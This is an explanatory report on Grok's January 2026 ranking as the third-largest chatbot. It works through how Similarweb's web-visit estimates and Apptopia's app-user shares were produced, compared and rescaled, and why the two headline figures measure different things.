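# Grok's rise to third-largest chatbot in January 2026, and how to judge the figures

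## What was reported about Grok in early 2026

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk started in 2023. Two claims about its size circulated in February 2026. Mordi, a writer for the news site Aigazine, reported that Grok's website drew about 314 million visits worldwide in January, which placed it third behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Mordi took that figure from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic and app use. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) reported that Grok also ranked third in the United States, with 17.8% of the market. Reuters took its data from Apptopia, a firm that estimates downloads and use of mobile apps.

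Both claims rest on real estimates, but of different things. Similarweb estimated worldwide sessions on a website, and Apptopia estimated how many people in the US opened an app on a given day. Neither figure ranks chatbots by overall use, and Grok has since lost third place. The figures came out in the weeks when Grok was producing sexualized images of real people without their consent.

### Grok, its owners and its rivals

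People can use Grok on its own website, in its mobile app, or inside X (formerly Twitter). X puts Grok on its navigation bar and includes premium access to it in some paid subscriptions. xAI bought X in March 2025, which gave its models an existing base of users, according to the article *xAI Blasts Off*. On 2 February 2026, Musk announced that his rocket company SpaceX was buying xAI, and the German broadcaster DW listed Grok and X among the products involved. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion.

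SpaceX's S-1, the disclosure document that the US securities regulator requires before a company sells shares to the public, became public in May 2026. In it, SpaceX reported about 550 million monthly users across Grok and X as of 31 March, about 117 million of whom used Grok's AI features. Many of those 117 million may never have opened Grok's website or app, and neither headline figure includes use of Grok inside X. Similarweb's tracker counts visits by web domain and leaves out assistants embedded in other products, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Gains Share As ChatGPT Declines In Similarweb Data* explained. Apptopia's shares cover chatbot apps.

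The main rivals are these:

- ChatGPT, from OpenAI, is the market leader, with about 5.7 billion web visits in January 2026.
- Gemini is Google's chatbot. Google also builds it into Search, Gmail and Android phones.
- Claude, from Anthropic, had far fewer users in January but held them longest, at 34.7 minutes a day in the app. It passed Grok in daily web visits in late February, according to Editor J (2026), in *Claude Surpasses Grok and DeepSeek in Web Traffic for the First Time*.
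- DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name, was Grok's nearest competitor for third place on the web.
- Meta AI belongs to Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

Microsoft's Copilot, which comes with Windows and Office, and Perplexity, an AI search service, also appear in most of the rankings.

### The order of the reports

Similarweb released the first figures on 22 January, from tracker data running to 16 January. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, published the worldwide shares of web traffic: ChatGPT 64.6%, Gemini 22%, Grok 3.5%, DeepSeek 3.3%, Claude 2.1%, Perplexity 1.9% and Copilot 1.1%. Grok had never before been ahead of DeepSeek in this tracker. *ChatGPT's AI traffic lead narrows as Gemini gains share* (2026), from the research firm EMARKETER, also noted that Grok had passed DeepSeek. Grok was third, but it had less than a sixth of Gemini's traffic.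 The total of 314 million visits came later because it covers the whole of January.

The US figures appeared on 3 February in two publications. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), a short brief by Apptopia's public relations director, gave Grok 15.2% of daily app users in January, its highest share yet, up from 12% in December. *New Data* (Kantrowitz, 2026), published in the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's newsletter, Big Technology, presented app shares he had obtained from Apptopia alongside Similarweb's web visits. It focused on ChatGPT, whose share of US daily app users had fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in a year, and included Grok as a supporting detail. Fortune (2026) repeated the numbers two days later, credited Big Technology, and asked what they meant for OpenAI's plans to go public.

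On 13 February, Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* that Grok had overtaken Copilot, Perplexity, DeepSeek and Claude among daily US app users. He connected part of the rise to a jump in downloads as news of the undressed images broke. Reuters also reported on Grok's rise that day, citing Apptopia as its source and crediting Big Technology with having the data first. Reuters gave Grok's January share as 17.8%, while Kantrowitz and Apptopia's own brief gave it as 15.2%. The figures differ because their totals include different sets of chatbots.

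Apptopia's brief, both newsletters, Fortune and Reuters all reported estimates for the US from a single firm, so their agreement doesn't make the number more reliable. Similarweb's web figures are separate evidence about a different kind of use.

### What the measures count

A visit is one session on a website. Similarweb's *Total Visits* defines it as starting when someone opens a page and ending once that person has been inactive for more than 30 minutes, with a new visit always starting at midnight. If Ana opens a chatbot's site at 9:00 a.m. and comes back to it at 9:20, she has made one visit. Returning at 3:00 p.m. makes a second, and a conversation that runs from shortly before midnight until 12:10 a.m. adds two more, for a total of four visits by one visitor.

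Daily active users (DAU) are the people who open an app on a given day, and a DAU figure for a month is usually the average over its days. Monthly active users (MAU) are the people who open the app at least once in a month. Apptopia's *MAU (Monthly Active Users)* notes that someone who opens the app once counts the same as someone who opens it ten times. Suppose an app has three users in a 30-day month. Ana opens it every day, Ben on nine days and Carla on three, so its MAU is 3 and its average DAU is 42 divided by 30, or 1.4. A second app has six users who each open it on five days, so its MAU is higher, at 6, but its average DAU is lower, at 1.

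The firms' definitions also affect their counts. According to its *Monthly Active Users*, Similarweb assumes that every device is a separate user, so a person with a phone and a tablet counts as two. Apptopia looks back 30 days from each date and averages the results, so its MAU for April includes some people who opened the app only in March. Adding up daily figures doesn't give a monthly one either. Amazon's *Engagement Reports*, a guide for app developers, warns against this because it counts the same person more than once.

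Similarweb and Apptopia rely on panel estimates, which project an observed sample to the whole population, because they do not have the chatbot companies' server records. Similarweb's *Daily Active Users (App)* describes weighting several data sources and scaling the result up to all mobile users in a country. Apptopia draws on a panel of devices and on the analytics accounts of more than 100,000 apps whose owners have consented. The panel has over 15 million devices, mostly in the US and Britain, according to Apptopia's *Don't Trade Trends You Don't Understand*. On that page, which promotes the panel data, Apptopia rates its confidence in the panel as "high" and in its aggregate estimates, including daily active users, as "medium".

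An invented example shows how such an estimate can go wrong. A country has a million phones, half of them owned by men, and on a certain day 4% of men and 1% of women open an app, so it has 25,000 users. A firm's panel of 1,000 phones contains 700 men and 300 women. It records 28 men and 3 women using the app, which scales up to an estimate of 31,000 users. The firm can correct the error by giving men less weight, but only if it knows that its panel has too many of them. Grok is more exposed to this error than ChatGPT. Kantrowitz reported that Apptopia put men at 82% of Grok's weekly users over six months, against 49.9% for ChatGPT.

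Market share is one product's share of total visits or total users. If ten people use chatbots one day, and eight open app A and four open app B because two open both, the apps' user counts add up to twelve. A's share is then 67%, although 80% of the people used it. Blacker estimated that about 20% of actual users had at least two AI apps, counting anyone who had opened a second app even once. When Apptopia later required at least five openings in a month, the proportion fell to 14%.

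A chatbot's market share and its usage can also move in opposite directions. Visits to ChatGPT's website grew by half between January 2025 and January 2026, from 3.8 billion to 5.7 billion, but its share of chatbot traffic dropped by more than 20 percentage points because its rivals grew faster. In June 2026, ChatGPT's share of US daily app users rose even though its own daily users fell by 1.7%, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), the July edition of the brief.

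Every market share depends on a comparison set, the list of products whose numbers make up the total. If four apps have 50, 25, 15 and 10 users, the third has a share of 15%. If the smallest app is left out, the third app's share rises to 16.7% without any new users. Leaving out a larger app would also raise its rank. Apptopia's March brief, Apptopia (2026), covered what it called the "top seven" chatbot apps. Apptopia also left Meta AI out of its US chart until July, when Blacker added the app and remarked that it was by then the fourth biggest.

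### How one product can be both third and fifth

Here are five invented chatbots over one month:

| Chatbot | Monthly users | Visits per user | Total visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| B | 600 | 8 | 4,800 |
| C | 300 | 3 | 900 |
| D | 250 | 4 | 1,000 |
| E | 100 | 15 | 1,500 |

E ranks last of the five by monthly users but third by visits, because its few users return so often. Both rankings are correct, and a headline writer could use either. The choice of comparison set also matters, because without C and D, E is third on both measures.

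Grok ranked fifth in a Pew Research Center survey of US adults on 17–23 February 2026, days after the Reuters report. *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 8% said they ever used Grok, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot and 14% for Meta AI. Pew asked people whether they ever used each chatbot, while Apptopia estimated how many people opened each app on an average day. A chatbot with a small, devoted following will do better on Apptopia's measure. Grok would also rank third in Pew's survey if Copilot and Meta AI were excluded.

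### Questions to ask of any ranking

1. What did the firm count? Heavy users weigh much more in a count of sessions than in a count of people. Graphite, a marketing firm, added up web visits and app sessions for six chatbots in September 2026 and gave ChatGPT more than 81% of them, with no rival at 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Apptopia's 45.3% for ChatGPT in January was a share of daily app users in one country. Some of the difference may be real change over eight months, but the two numbers were never measures of the same thing.

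2. Where? Among the same seven apps in February 2026, Apptopia gave ChatGPT 42% of daily users in the US and 57% worldwide. A national share says little about the world, and a worldwide rank says little about any one country.

3. Among which products? Look for well-known names that are missing. It also helps to add up the shares in the article: if two or three products already make 100%, the total contains nothing else.

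4. Over what period? An earlier January reading of Similarweb's tracker had DeepSeek at 3.7% and Grok at 3.4%, as Search Engine Journal reported, and by 16 January the order had flipped. When the gap is a few tenths of a point, the choice of dates can decide who is third.

5. Who produced the number, and from what? Outside firms estimate from samples. A company can count on its own servers, but it also chooses which count to publish. At a staff meeting on 11 February an xAI executive announced 6 billion generated images in 30 days, against 1 billion that Google had posted for its own image tool. That is a number of images, and it gives no indication of how many people made them.

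## Checking the web ranking of 314 million visits

The figure of 314 million visits is almost certainly a real Similarweb estimate, and it puts Grok's website third in January 2026. But Grok led DeepSeek by only about 5%, and Similarweb's estimates for single sites are often off by more than that. Gemini, in second place, had over six times as many visits as Grok.

### The monthly figures

Similarweb's review of 2025 gives monthly visits for seven chatbot sites, but it ends in December. An Aigazine article reports that Grok's visits rose 15.81% in January and DeepSeek's fell 9.29%. Applying those rates to Similarweb's December figures gives 314.0 million visits for Grok and 298.3 million for DeepSeek, exactly as Mordi reported. The totals therefore fit Similarweb's series, and a copying error is unlikely.

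The table shows visits to each site in millions. The last row comes from Mordi and the others from Similarweb.

| Month | Grok | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1.2 | 277.9 | 276.7 |
| February | 51.5 | 614.7 | 563.3 |
| March | 202.7 | 510.6 | 307.9 |
| April | 196.1 | 480.1 | 284.0 |
| May | 178.6 | 436.2 | 257.6 |
| June | 158.3 | 385.8 | 227.5 |
| July | 201.5 | 350.5 | 149.0 |
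| August | 190.9 | 319.3 | 128.3 |
| September | 176.7 | 333.0 | 156.3 |
| October | 204.3 | 355.3 | 151.0 |
| November | 234.4 | 345.7 | 111.3 |
| December | 271.2 | 328.9 | 57.7 |
| January 2026 | 314.0 | 298.3 | −15.7 |

DeepSeek was second, ahead of Gemini, until April 2025, then third until December. Grok was fourth in every month from March except October, when Perplexity was ahead of it. Similarweb put Grok's growth over 2025 at 22,388%, but the figure is that large only because the site had hardly any visitors in January 2025, when Grok was still mainly a feature of X.

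Similarweb's numbers are more dependable than its commentary. Its review wrongly attributes DeepSeek's jump in February 2025 to the release of a model called DeepSeek V4. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) names R1 as the DeepSeek model that surprised the world that year. *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025) still listed V3 as DeepSeek's prominent model in December 2025.

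The surge also began before February. Similarweb wrote at the time that excitement grew after DeepSeek launched its consumer app on 10 January. The site had averaged about 300,000 visits a day in December 2024, or some 9 million a month, so January's 277.9 million was already a thirtyfold increase. Similarweb's figure of 18% growth for DeepSeek over 2025 starts from that January, so it doesn't show the surge or the long decline that followed.

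Similarweb's *Top AI Tools by Web and App Usage (August 2025 Data)* also wrongly states that DeepSeek had lost over half of its monthly visits since May 2025. The firm's own figures show a fall of 27%.

### How Grok passed DeepSeek

DeepSeek led Grok by 57.7 million visits in December and trailed it by 15.7 million in January, a swing of 73.4 million. Grok's gain of 42.8 million visits made up 58% of the swing, and DeepSeek's loss of 30.6 million made up the other 42%. Both changes were necessary for Grok to overtake DeepSeek, because Grok's January total of 314.0 million was below DeepSeek's December total of 328.9 million, and Grok's December total of 271.2 million was below DeepSeek's reduced January total.

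Grok's growth and DeepSeek's decline both changed the gap between the two sites, but the share due to each depends heavily on the starting month. Between September and January, Grok's growth accounts for 80% of the change. If the count starts at DeepSeek's peak in February 2025, DeepSeek's decline accounts for 55%. Grok did grow in the autumn, but DeepSeek had already lost almost half its traffic by then.

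The daily figures were also close, with the two sites about half a million visits apart on average. Mordi reported that Grok drew a steady 9 to 11 million visits a day throughout January, while DeepSeek's traffic was more erratic, with sharp drops and occasional peaks as high as Grok's.

PPC Land's traffic shares for mid-January show the same narrow gap, with Grok at 3.5% and DeepSeek at 3.3%. These figures also come from Similarweb, so they don't independently confirm Grok's lead. DeepSeek was ahead in the previous reading, which followed the winter break. Search Engine Journal reports that daily visits to all the tools fell to August and September levels during the break, so some of the change between the two readings may be seasonal.

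### How Similarweb estimates visits

Similarweb's January page for grok.com carries the label "estimated data" and invites the site's owner to connect Google Analytics, a tool that many owners use to count their own visitors. Similarweb builds such estimates from four kinds of data:

- visitor counts that the owners of other websites and apps share with it
- browsing data from devices that run Similarweb's own consumer products
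- data from partners, including internet providers, measurement companies and advertising platforms
- public information that it collects automatically from websites and apps

Similarweb cleans and merges this material, then trains statistical models on it. The shared visitor counts are especially useful because the firm can check its estimates against them and correct the models.

As a simplified example, suppose Similarweb's devices record 2,000 visits to a news site whose owner has shared a true count of 100,000, so each recorded visit stands for 50. The devices also record 3,000 visits to a chatbot whose owner shares nothing, and the firm estimates 150,000. If the chatbot's users are only half as likely as the news site's readers to have one of those devices, the true number is 300,000, and Similarweb has no direct way to discover the error.

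New data can also change Similarweb's estimates even if people's behaviour stays the same. Similarweb once told customers that estimated desktop visits to sites in the UK and Japan might rise over several months because it had obtained more direct measurements there. Early figures can change too. Similarweb releases each month's data by the 10th of the next month, and Kantrowitz published his January figures on 3 February. He quoted a preliminary estimate that Gemini had grown by 17%, while Aigazine gave 19.21%, a difference of about 2% in Gemini's total.

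### Whether a lead of 5% is reliable

Similarweb expects its estimates to follow the same trend as a site's own records, but not to match them exactly. It says its estimates are more accurate for larger sites, which should help with Grok and DeepSeek. There is no perfect benchmark, though, because even two tools that measure a site directly can differ by up to 30%.

*Measuring user interactions with websites* (Jansen, Jung and colleagues, 2022) compared Similarweb with Google Analytics for 86 sites, using monthly averages from September 2019 to August 2020. Similarweb's estimate of visits was lower for 66 sites, higher for 15 and within about 5% for five. The paper gives the overall shortfall as 19.4%, but its reported totals, 1,704 million visits in Google Analytics and 1,060 million in Similarweb, imply a shortfall of 38%.

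The errors for grok.com could be larger still, because all 86 sites had given Similarweb access to their Google Analytics accounts and grok.com apparently had not. The researchers had also dropped five other sites because the two services' figures for them differed by orders of magnitude.

Similarweb did much better at ranking the sites. Its ranking by visits had a correlation of 0.954 with that of Google Analytics, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the sites in the sample ranged from about 2,000 to 292 million visits a month. Sites of such different sizes are easy to rank, so the high correlation is weak evidence that Similarweb can correctly order two sites whose visits differ by only 5%.

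The ranking can be right even if Similarweb's counts are far off, as long as the errors for Grok and DeepSeek are similar. If Similarweb missed 20% of the visits to each, Grok would still be ahead. If it missed 10% of Grok's visits and 20% of DeepSeek's, the true totals would be about 349 million and 373 million, and DeepSeek would have kept third place.

The monthly trends are better evidence than the ranking. If each site's percentage error stays roughly constant from month to month, Grok grew by about 16% in January and DeepSeek shrank by about 9%, even if their visit totals are wrong. Grok was clearly catching up, but it may have passed DeepSeek somewhat earlier or later than the estimates indicate. The gap was no wider in February, when Grok had 3.4% of traffic and DeepSeek 3.2%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*.

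### What a visit to grok.com leaves out

The count excludes Grok's mobile app. Aigazine reported that Similarweb estimated the app had just over 60 million monthly users in January, up from about 47 million in December.

The count also leaves out Grok's use through other companies' software. Similarweb's *AI Global* (2025), an edition of its tracker, excludes use through an API, which lets one company's program send requests to another company's model. If a business built Grok into its customer service and sent it a million questions a day, those questions would add no visits to grok.com's total.

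The third omission from the web count is use of Grok inside X. Meta AI shows how much a web count can miss when a company puts its chatbot inside a social network. Its website had 21.6 million visits in December, less than a tenth of Grok's, yet in Pew's February survey more American adults said they used Meta AI than Grok. Most of Grok's rivals in the web ranking are also used to some extent inside other products.

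### The larger figure of 385.7 million

In a separate article, Mordi reported a January total of 385.7 million visits, also from Similarweb. About 80% went directly to Grok, and the other 20% came through what Mordi calls embedded platform access, which had stayed between 60 and 75 million visits a month since October. The difference between 385.7 million and 314.0 million is 71.7 million, or 19% of the larger total. That is close to the embedded share, so the larger total appears to be the same count with embedded visits added.

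Mordi doesn't define embedded access, but it probably means visits to Grok's pages on X's website. It can't cover people who use Grok in X's mobile app, because the total includes only desktop and mobile web visits.

Grok would have overtaken DeepSeek a month sooner if embedded visits were included. Its own site had 271.2 million visits in December, and adding 60 million embedded visits would have brought it to 331.2 million, just above DeepSeek's 328.9 million. However, the comparison is fair only if it includes the other chatbots' embedded visits too. The 314 million figure is better for ranking websites, while 385.7 million is closer to Grok's total use on the web.

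### Services missing from the ranking

Similarweb's tracker compares what it calls general AI tools and puts Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, in a separate category. The headline shares also omit other services. For August 2025, Similarweb estimated 99.1 million visits to AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models, and 63.8 million to NotebookLM, Google's research assistant. Two Chinese services, Quark and Doubao, had about 87 million and 74 million. None of the four would have outranked Grok, which had 190.9 million that month. The main table in that article also omits Grok, although its visits would have put it fourth.

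A ranking that covers a wider category can produce a very different order. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, included coding assistants and other AI tools in its ranking for 2025. It placed Claude second, Gemini fourth, Character.AI fifth, Grok ninth and DeepSeek tenth. Claude and Gemini ranked far from their places in Similarweb's figures, so the two firms were evidently measuring different kinds of activity.

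Grok's rank varies by country too. In Similarweb's *Top AI Chatbots and Tools Websites Ranking in United Kingdom* (2026), Claude was third in January and Grok fifth. OpenAI's company website was fourth, so Grok would be fourth in a list of chatbots alone.

### The distance to second place

ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits in January, 18 times Grok's total. Gemini's site had about 2 billion, more than six times Grok's total, and Fortune noted from preliminary data that it had passed 2 billion for the first time. At the growth rate Aigazine reported, Gemini gained about 333 million visits in January, more than Grok's total for the month.

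Similarweb estimated that the average visit to Grok lasted 12 minutes and 20 seconds and covered 20.6 pages, compared with 6 minutes and 23 seconds and 3.75 pages for ChatGPT. Multiplying the average length by the number of visits suggests that people spent about nine times as long on ChatGPT's site as on Grok's, although ChatGPT had 18 times as many visits.

That calculation is less reliable than the count of visits. Jansen and colleagues found that Similarweb's average session was more than twice as long as Google Analytics', and the two services' rankings by session length had a correlation of only 0.536.

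### Research based on web traffic

*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a World Bank working paper by Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), tracked 60 AI tools with data from Semrush, another firm that estimates web traffic. Semrush and Similarweb both placed Grok and DeepSeek among the five most visited in April 2025, but Semrush estimated 4.5 billion visits to ChatGPT and Similarweb 5.14 billion, 14% more. A gap that large for the best-known chatbot is another reason not to rely on Grok's 5% lead.

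Liu and colleagues caution that Semrush has limited data from search engines other than Google, especially Baidu, which makes its figures for China less accurate. DeepSeek gets about a third of its users from East Asia. If Similarweb has the same weakness, it underestimates DeepSeek more than Grok, and DeepSeek may have had more visits than Grok in January. They also warn that Semrush sometimes revises past figures when it updates its algorithms, so numbers retrieved on different dates may not be comparable.

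*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), from the research organization RAND, covers visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot sites. The Chinese share rose from 2–3% in 2024 to 13% in February 2025, then fell to about 6% by August, according to a summary on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026). DeepSeek's share among the seven sites in Similarweb's review also fell, from 12% in February to 4% in August. PPC Land was therefore wrong to say that DeepSeek peaked at 4.5% in June, which was only its highest share on the few dates PPC Land compared.

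Wang and Siler-Evans acknowledge that web traffic does not capture organizations that download an open model and run it themselves. DeepSeek makes its models available for download, so a ranking of websites could show it losing visitors but miss growth in the use of its models by people who run them themselves.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, used Similarweb's data for *How people are using GenAI chatbots* but left Grok out. The paper estimates how many people in 37 countries visited ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in a given month, counting each person once. It treats those three sites as sufficient because users of other chatbots almost always visit at least one of them too. If that is right, very few of Grok's 314 million visits came from people who used only Grok.

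The OECD paper notes that the data exclude app users and may reflect biases in Similarweb's panel. It also compares its results with other estimates of AI use by country, finding correlations of 0.63 with a survey by the EU's statistics office and 0.78 with Microsoft's figures. Those checks support Similarweb's broad picture of where people use chatbots, but they don't test whether it can tell which of Grok and DeepSeek has more traffic when the two are nearly equal.

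## Checking the US market share of 17.8%

Apptopia's brief put Grok's share of US daily app users in January 2026 at 15.2%, while Reuters, citing Apptopia, reported 17.8%. Both figures almost certainly come from the same estimates. The 15.2% is Grok's share among seven chatbot apps, and the 17.8% is very probably its share among only three: ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

That explanation is an inference from the numbers. Reuters did not name the apps in its total, and none of the monthly briefs Apptopia published from January to September includes the 17.8%. The lower figure is better for most purposes, but it leaves out Meta AI, whose January numbers are not in the briefs.

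### How Apptopia estimates app use

Apptopia sells "modeled estimates", which cover whole app stores, and device-level data, which come from its panel of phones. Its website lists daily and monthly users under the modeled estimates, and one person's use of several apps under the device-level data. The market shares therefore probably come from the models, and the figures on people with two or more chatbots probably come from the panel. The briefs don't confirm this, however, and TechFinitive's *ChatGPT’s AI dominance is waning badly* linked the shares to the panel's 15 million devices.

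Apptopia's models start from the real numbers for more than 225,000 apps, whose owners share data on downloads, revenue and advertising, according to the company's help page. Every hour, Apptopia also collects public information about the apps in Apple's and Google's stores, such as their rank, price and ratings. The models are trained to relate this public information to the real numbers, then estimate the numbers for apps whose owners don't share them. Apptopia calls this reverse engineering the stores' ranking algorithms, and reasons that an app's rank depends on how fast it gains users and how much its existing users open it.

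Suppose two apps that share their data rank 10th and 30th in a store, and have 900,000 and 300,000 daily users. A chatbot that shares no data ranks 20th, so a crude model puts it halfway between them, at 600,000. Now suppose the chatbot reached 20th place because a news story led half a million people to download it in a week, and most of them never opened it again. Its rank would have risen much more than its daily use, and the estimate would be too high.

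Grok's downloads jumped at the start of January (Kantrowitz, 2026), so the January estimate is more prone to this error than an estimate for a month with steady downloads. Apptopia's actual models are more elaborate and may correct for it, but the firm treats part of its method as a trade secret.

Apptopia tests its models every month on real data that it did not use to build them. Its help page describes this test for downloads and revenue, but not for daily users. Elsewhere the firm gives a 20% margin of error for absolute values. It claims to be more accurate on trends, growth rates and market share, but gives no margin for them.

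Grok would still rank third among the seven apps, though barely, if the estimates were off by 20%. The next largest app was Copilot, with about 10%. If Apptopia had overstated Grok's users by 20% and understated Copilot's by 20%, the corrected figures would be 12.7 for Grok and 12.5 for Copilot, on the scale of the original shares. Apptopia doesn't say whether 20% is its largest error or a typical one.

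### From 15.2% to 17.8%

Reuters reported January 2026 shares of 52.9% for ChatGPT, 29.4% for Gemini and 17.8% for Grok. These add up to 100.1%, or 100% allowing for rounding, which leaves no share for any other chatbot. In Blacker's February brief, the same three apps had 45.3%, 25.2% and 15.2%, a total of 85.7%.

Other apps must account for the missing 14.3%, and Apptopia's later briefs show which ones. Blacker wrote in April that Copilot stayed near 10% from January to March, and DeepSeek had about 1% in March. Blacker's March brief put Claude at about 1.5% in January and Perplexity at just under 2% in February. Together the four had about 14.5%, which is close to the missing amount, though the figures come from slightly different months.

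Dividing each of Apptopia's shares by the total for the three apps removes the other four apps from the comparison. For Grok, 15.2 divided by 85.7 is 17.7%. The table shows the same calculation for each app and for January 2025, when the three shares totaled 85.4%.

| Month and app | Apptopia's share | Share among the three apps | Reuters's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026: ChatGPT | 45.3% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
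| January 2026: Gemini | 25.2% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| January 2026: Grok | 15.2% | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| January 2025: ChatGPT | 69.1% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| January 2025: Gemini | 14.7% | 17.2% | 17.3% |
| January 2025: Grok | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Four of the six results match exactly, and rounding can explain the other two. Apptopia's 15.2% could be rounded from any value between 15.15% and 15.25%, and an unrounded value of 15.23% would give 17.8%.

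These small mismatches also suggest that Reuters's numbers were calculated from unrounded data, because rescaling the published percentages gives 17.7% for Grok, not 17.8%. Apptopia may well, therefore, have supplied either the three-app shares or the user counts behind them.

The December figures fit too. Apptopia gave Grok 12% and Reuters gave it 14%, and 12 divided by 14 is 85.7%. This check is weaker because the shares are rounded to whole numbers, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 79% to 93%.

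Apptopia probably did not revise its estimates in the ten days between its brief and the Reuters article. A revision would be unlikely to raise all three apps' shares by the same proportion, about 17%. Blacker also still gave ChatGPT's January share as 45.3% in May.

The smaller total makes Grok's share look larger but hardly changes its growth rate. Its share rose by about 27% between December and January on either basis, and more than ninefold over the year. TechFinitive reported that Grok was up around three percentage points from a year earlier, but that was its gain since December. Its gain over the year was 13.6 points.

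### How many people the percentages represent

The February brief has no user count for Grok, but later briefs allow a rough estimate. In March, DeepSeek had 114,000 daily users in the US and a share of about 1%, which implies a total of about 11 million daily users for the seven apps. Copilot had 1.1 million US daily users that month, according to Apptopia, and a share near 10%, which also implies a total of 11 million.

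Blacker reported that the market had grown 5% since February and 22% since September. The total was therefore about 9 million in September and 10.5 million in February. If the January total was around 10 million, Grok had about 1.5 million daily users in the US and ChatGPT about 4.5 million.

The US number for ChatGPT looks much too small. The consultancy report *Three Bets on AIs Future* (Charles River Associates, 2026) estimated that ChatGPT had more than 390 million daily users in December 2025. If both estimates were right, only about 1% of ChatGPT's daily users would be in the US, which is hard to believe of OpenAI's home market.

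Apptopia's published counts are therefore probably far too low, or cover only some of the people who use the apps. Its percentages could still be roughly right if it misses a similar proportion of every app's users. If it misses a larger proportion of ChatGPT's users than of Grok's, its figure for Grok's share is too high.

### The effect of leaving out Meta AI

Apptopia left Meta AI out of its US chart until July 2026, although it was already tracking the app. Blacker's May brief included Meta AI in a worldwide comparison, along with Microsoft 365 Copilot and Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral.

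Adding an app to a comparison set lowers the share of every other app in it. Suppose the original apps have T daily users in total and Grok's share is s, so Grok has s × T users. Adding an app with A daily users raises the total to T + A, and the new app's share is m = A / (T + A). Grok's share falls to s × T / (T + A), which equals s × (1 − m).

Meta AI had 15% of US daily users in June, according to Apptopia. If Meta AI's share had been the same in January, Grok's would have been 15.2% × 0.85, or 12.9%. ChatGPT would have had 38.5% and Gemini 21.4%, and Grok would have been fourth, behind Meta AI.

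Grok loses third place when m > s × (1 − m), or equivalently when m > s / (1 + s). With s at 15.2%, the threshold is 13.2%. Grok therefore drops to fourth if Meta AI's app has more daily users than Grok's app, which has about 1.5 million by the rough estimate above. Apptopia put Meta AI's daily users at 2 million in July.

It is unclear whether Meta AI had already passed that threshold in January. When Apptopia added the app, it called Meta AI the fourth biggest chatbot "at this point", without saying when it became so large. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) put Meta AI well ahead of Grok in February. But some respondents may have used Meta AI only inside Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, and Apptopia counts only its separate app.

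Apptopia's data therefore support only the claim that Grok was third in January among seven chatbot apps, not among all chatbot apps. Reuters called Grok the third most-used chatbot in the country, a broader claim that would also have to cover websites and chatbots inside other products.

Apptopia itself has warned against treating app figures as a measure of overall use. When Meta AI's app passed Gemini's in August, the firm said it was not claiming that Meta AI had more users overall, and noted that people can reach Gemini in several other ways. *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, the Fortune article on the January data (Nolan, 2026), adds that app figures also miss use through an API, which businesses prefer.

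The new set of apps also makes market shares harder to compare over time. An app with 10% of the old total would drop to 8.5% when Meta AI was added with 15% of the new total, even if the app kept all its users.

### ChatGPT's unexplained 35%

Blacker's 15 January brief, with data up to December 2025, put ChatGPT at about 35% of US daily users and close to 50% worldwide. The next brief put it at 45.3% of US daily users in January.

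According to Apptopia's later figures, ChatGPT did not gain ten points in a month. Blacker described the fall in its US share in March as the fourth monthly decline in a row, so its share in December must have been higher than the 45.3% it had in January. He also later reported that its worldwide share fell from 73% in August to 57% in February, which makes a worldwide share near 50% in December unlikely.

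A longer list of apps would lower both numbers. To bring ChatGPT's US share from 45.3% down to 35%, the added apps would need to make up about 23% of the new total, and more if ChatGPT's December share was well above 45.3%. With those apps included, Grok's December share would have been at most 9.3%, rather than 12%.

But Apptopia may also have revised its estimates or made a mistake. The text of the January brief doesn't list the apps, and the later briefs don't mention the discrepancy, so the reason is unknown. Charles River Associates gives a third figure for December, 78.5% of "the mobile market".

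The ten-point gap is about twice Grok's lead over Copilot in January, so comparing a share from the January brief with one from a later brief could show a false rise or fall.

### When one person uses several apps

Grok's 15.2% is its share of a total that counts people twice if they open two apps in a day, so it is not the percentage of people who opened Grok. Surveys usually report percentages of people, which can add up to more than 100%. Pew's figures for US adults' use of seven chatbots add up to 116%, even though many adults use none of them.

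Kantrowitz reported that the proportion of chatbot users with more than one app rose from 5% in late 2023 to 20% two years later. In Apptopia's stricter count for the second quarter of 2026, which left out apps that people had only tried, 86% of users had one app, 11% had two and 3% had three or more. The 14% with more than one app is not evidence of a decline from 20%, because the definition had changed.

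Under the stricter count, every 100 people count as at least 117 app users: 86 from people with one app, 22 from people with two, and at least 9 from people with three or more. If the apps' users overlapped as much on a single day, an app with 15.2% of all app users would have 17.8 users for every 100 people.

That is exactly Reuters's figure for Grok, but Reuters is very unlikely to have reported percentages of people instead of shares among three apps. Its shares for January 2025 were also about 17% higher than Apptopia's, so the overlap would have to have been just as large a year earlier, when fewer people used several apps. The overlap should also be smaller on a single day than over a month, because many people with two apps don't open both every day.

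In January, 58.3% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT, but only 1.4% of ChatGPT's users also used Claude, according to Blacker. Both percentages describe the same group of people, and they differ because Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT.

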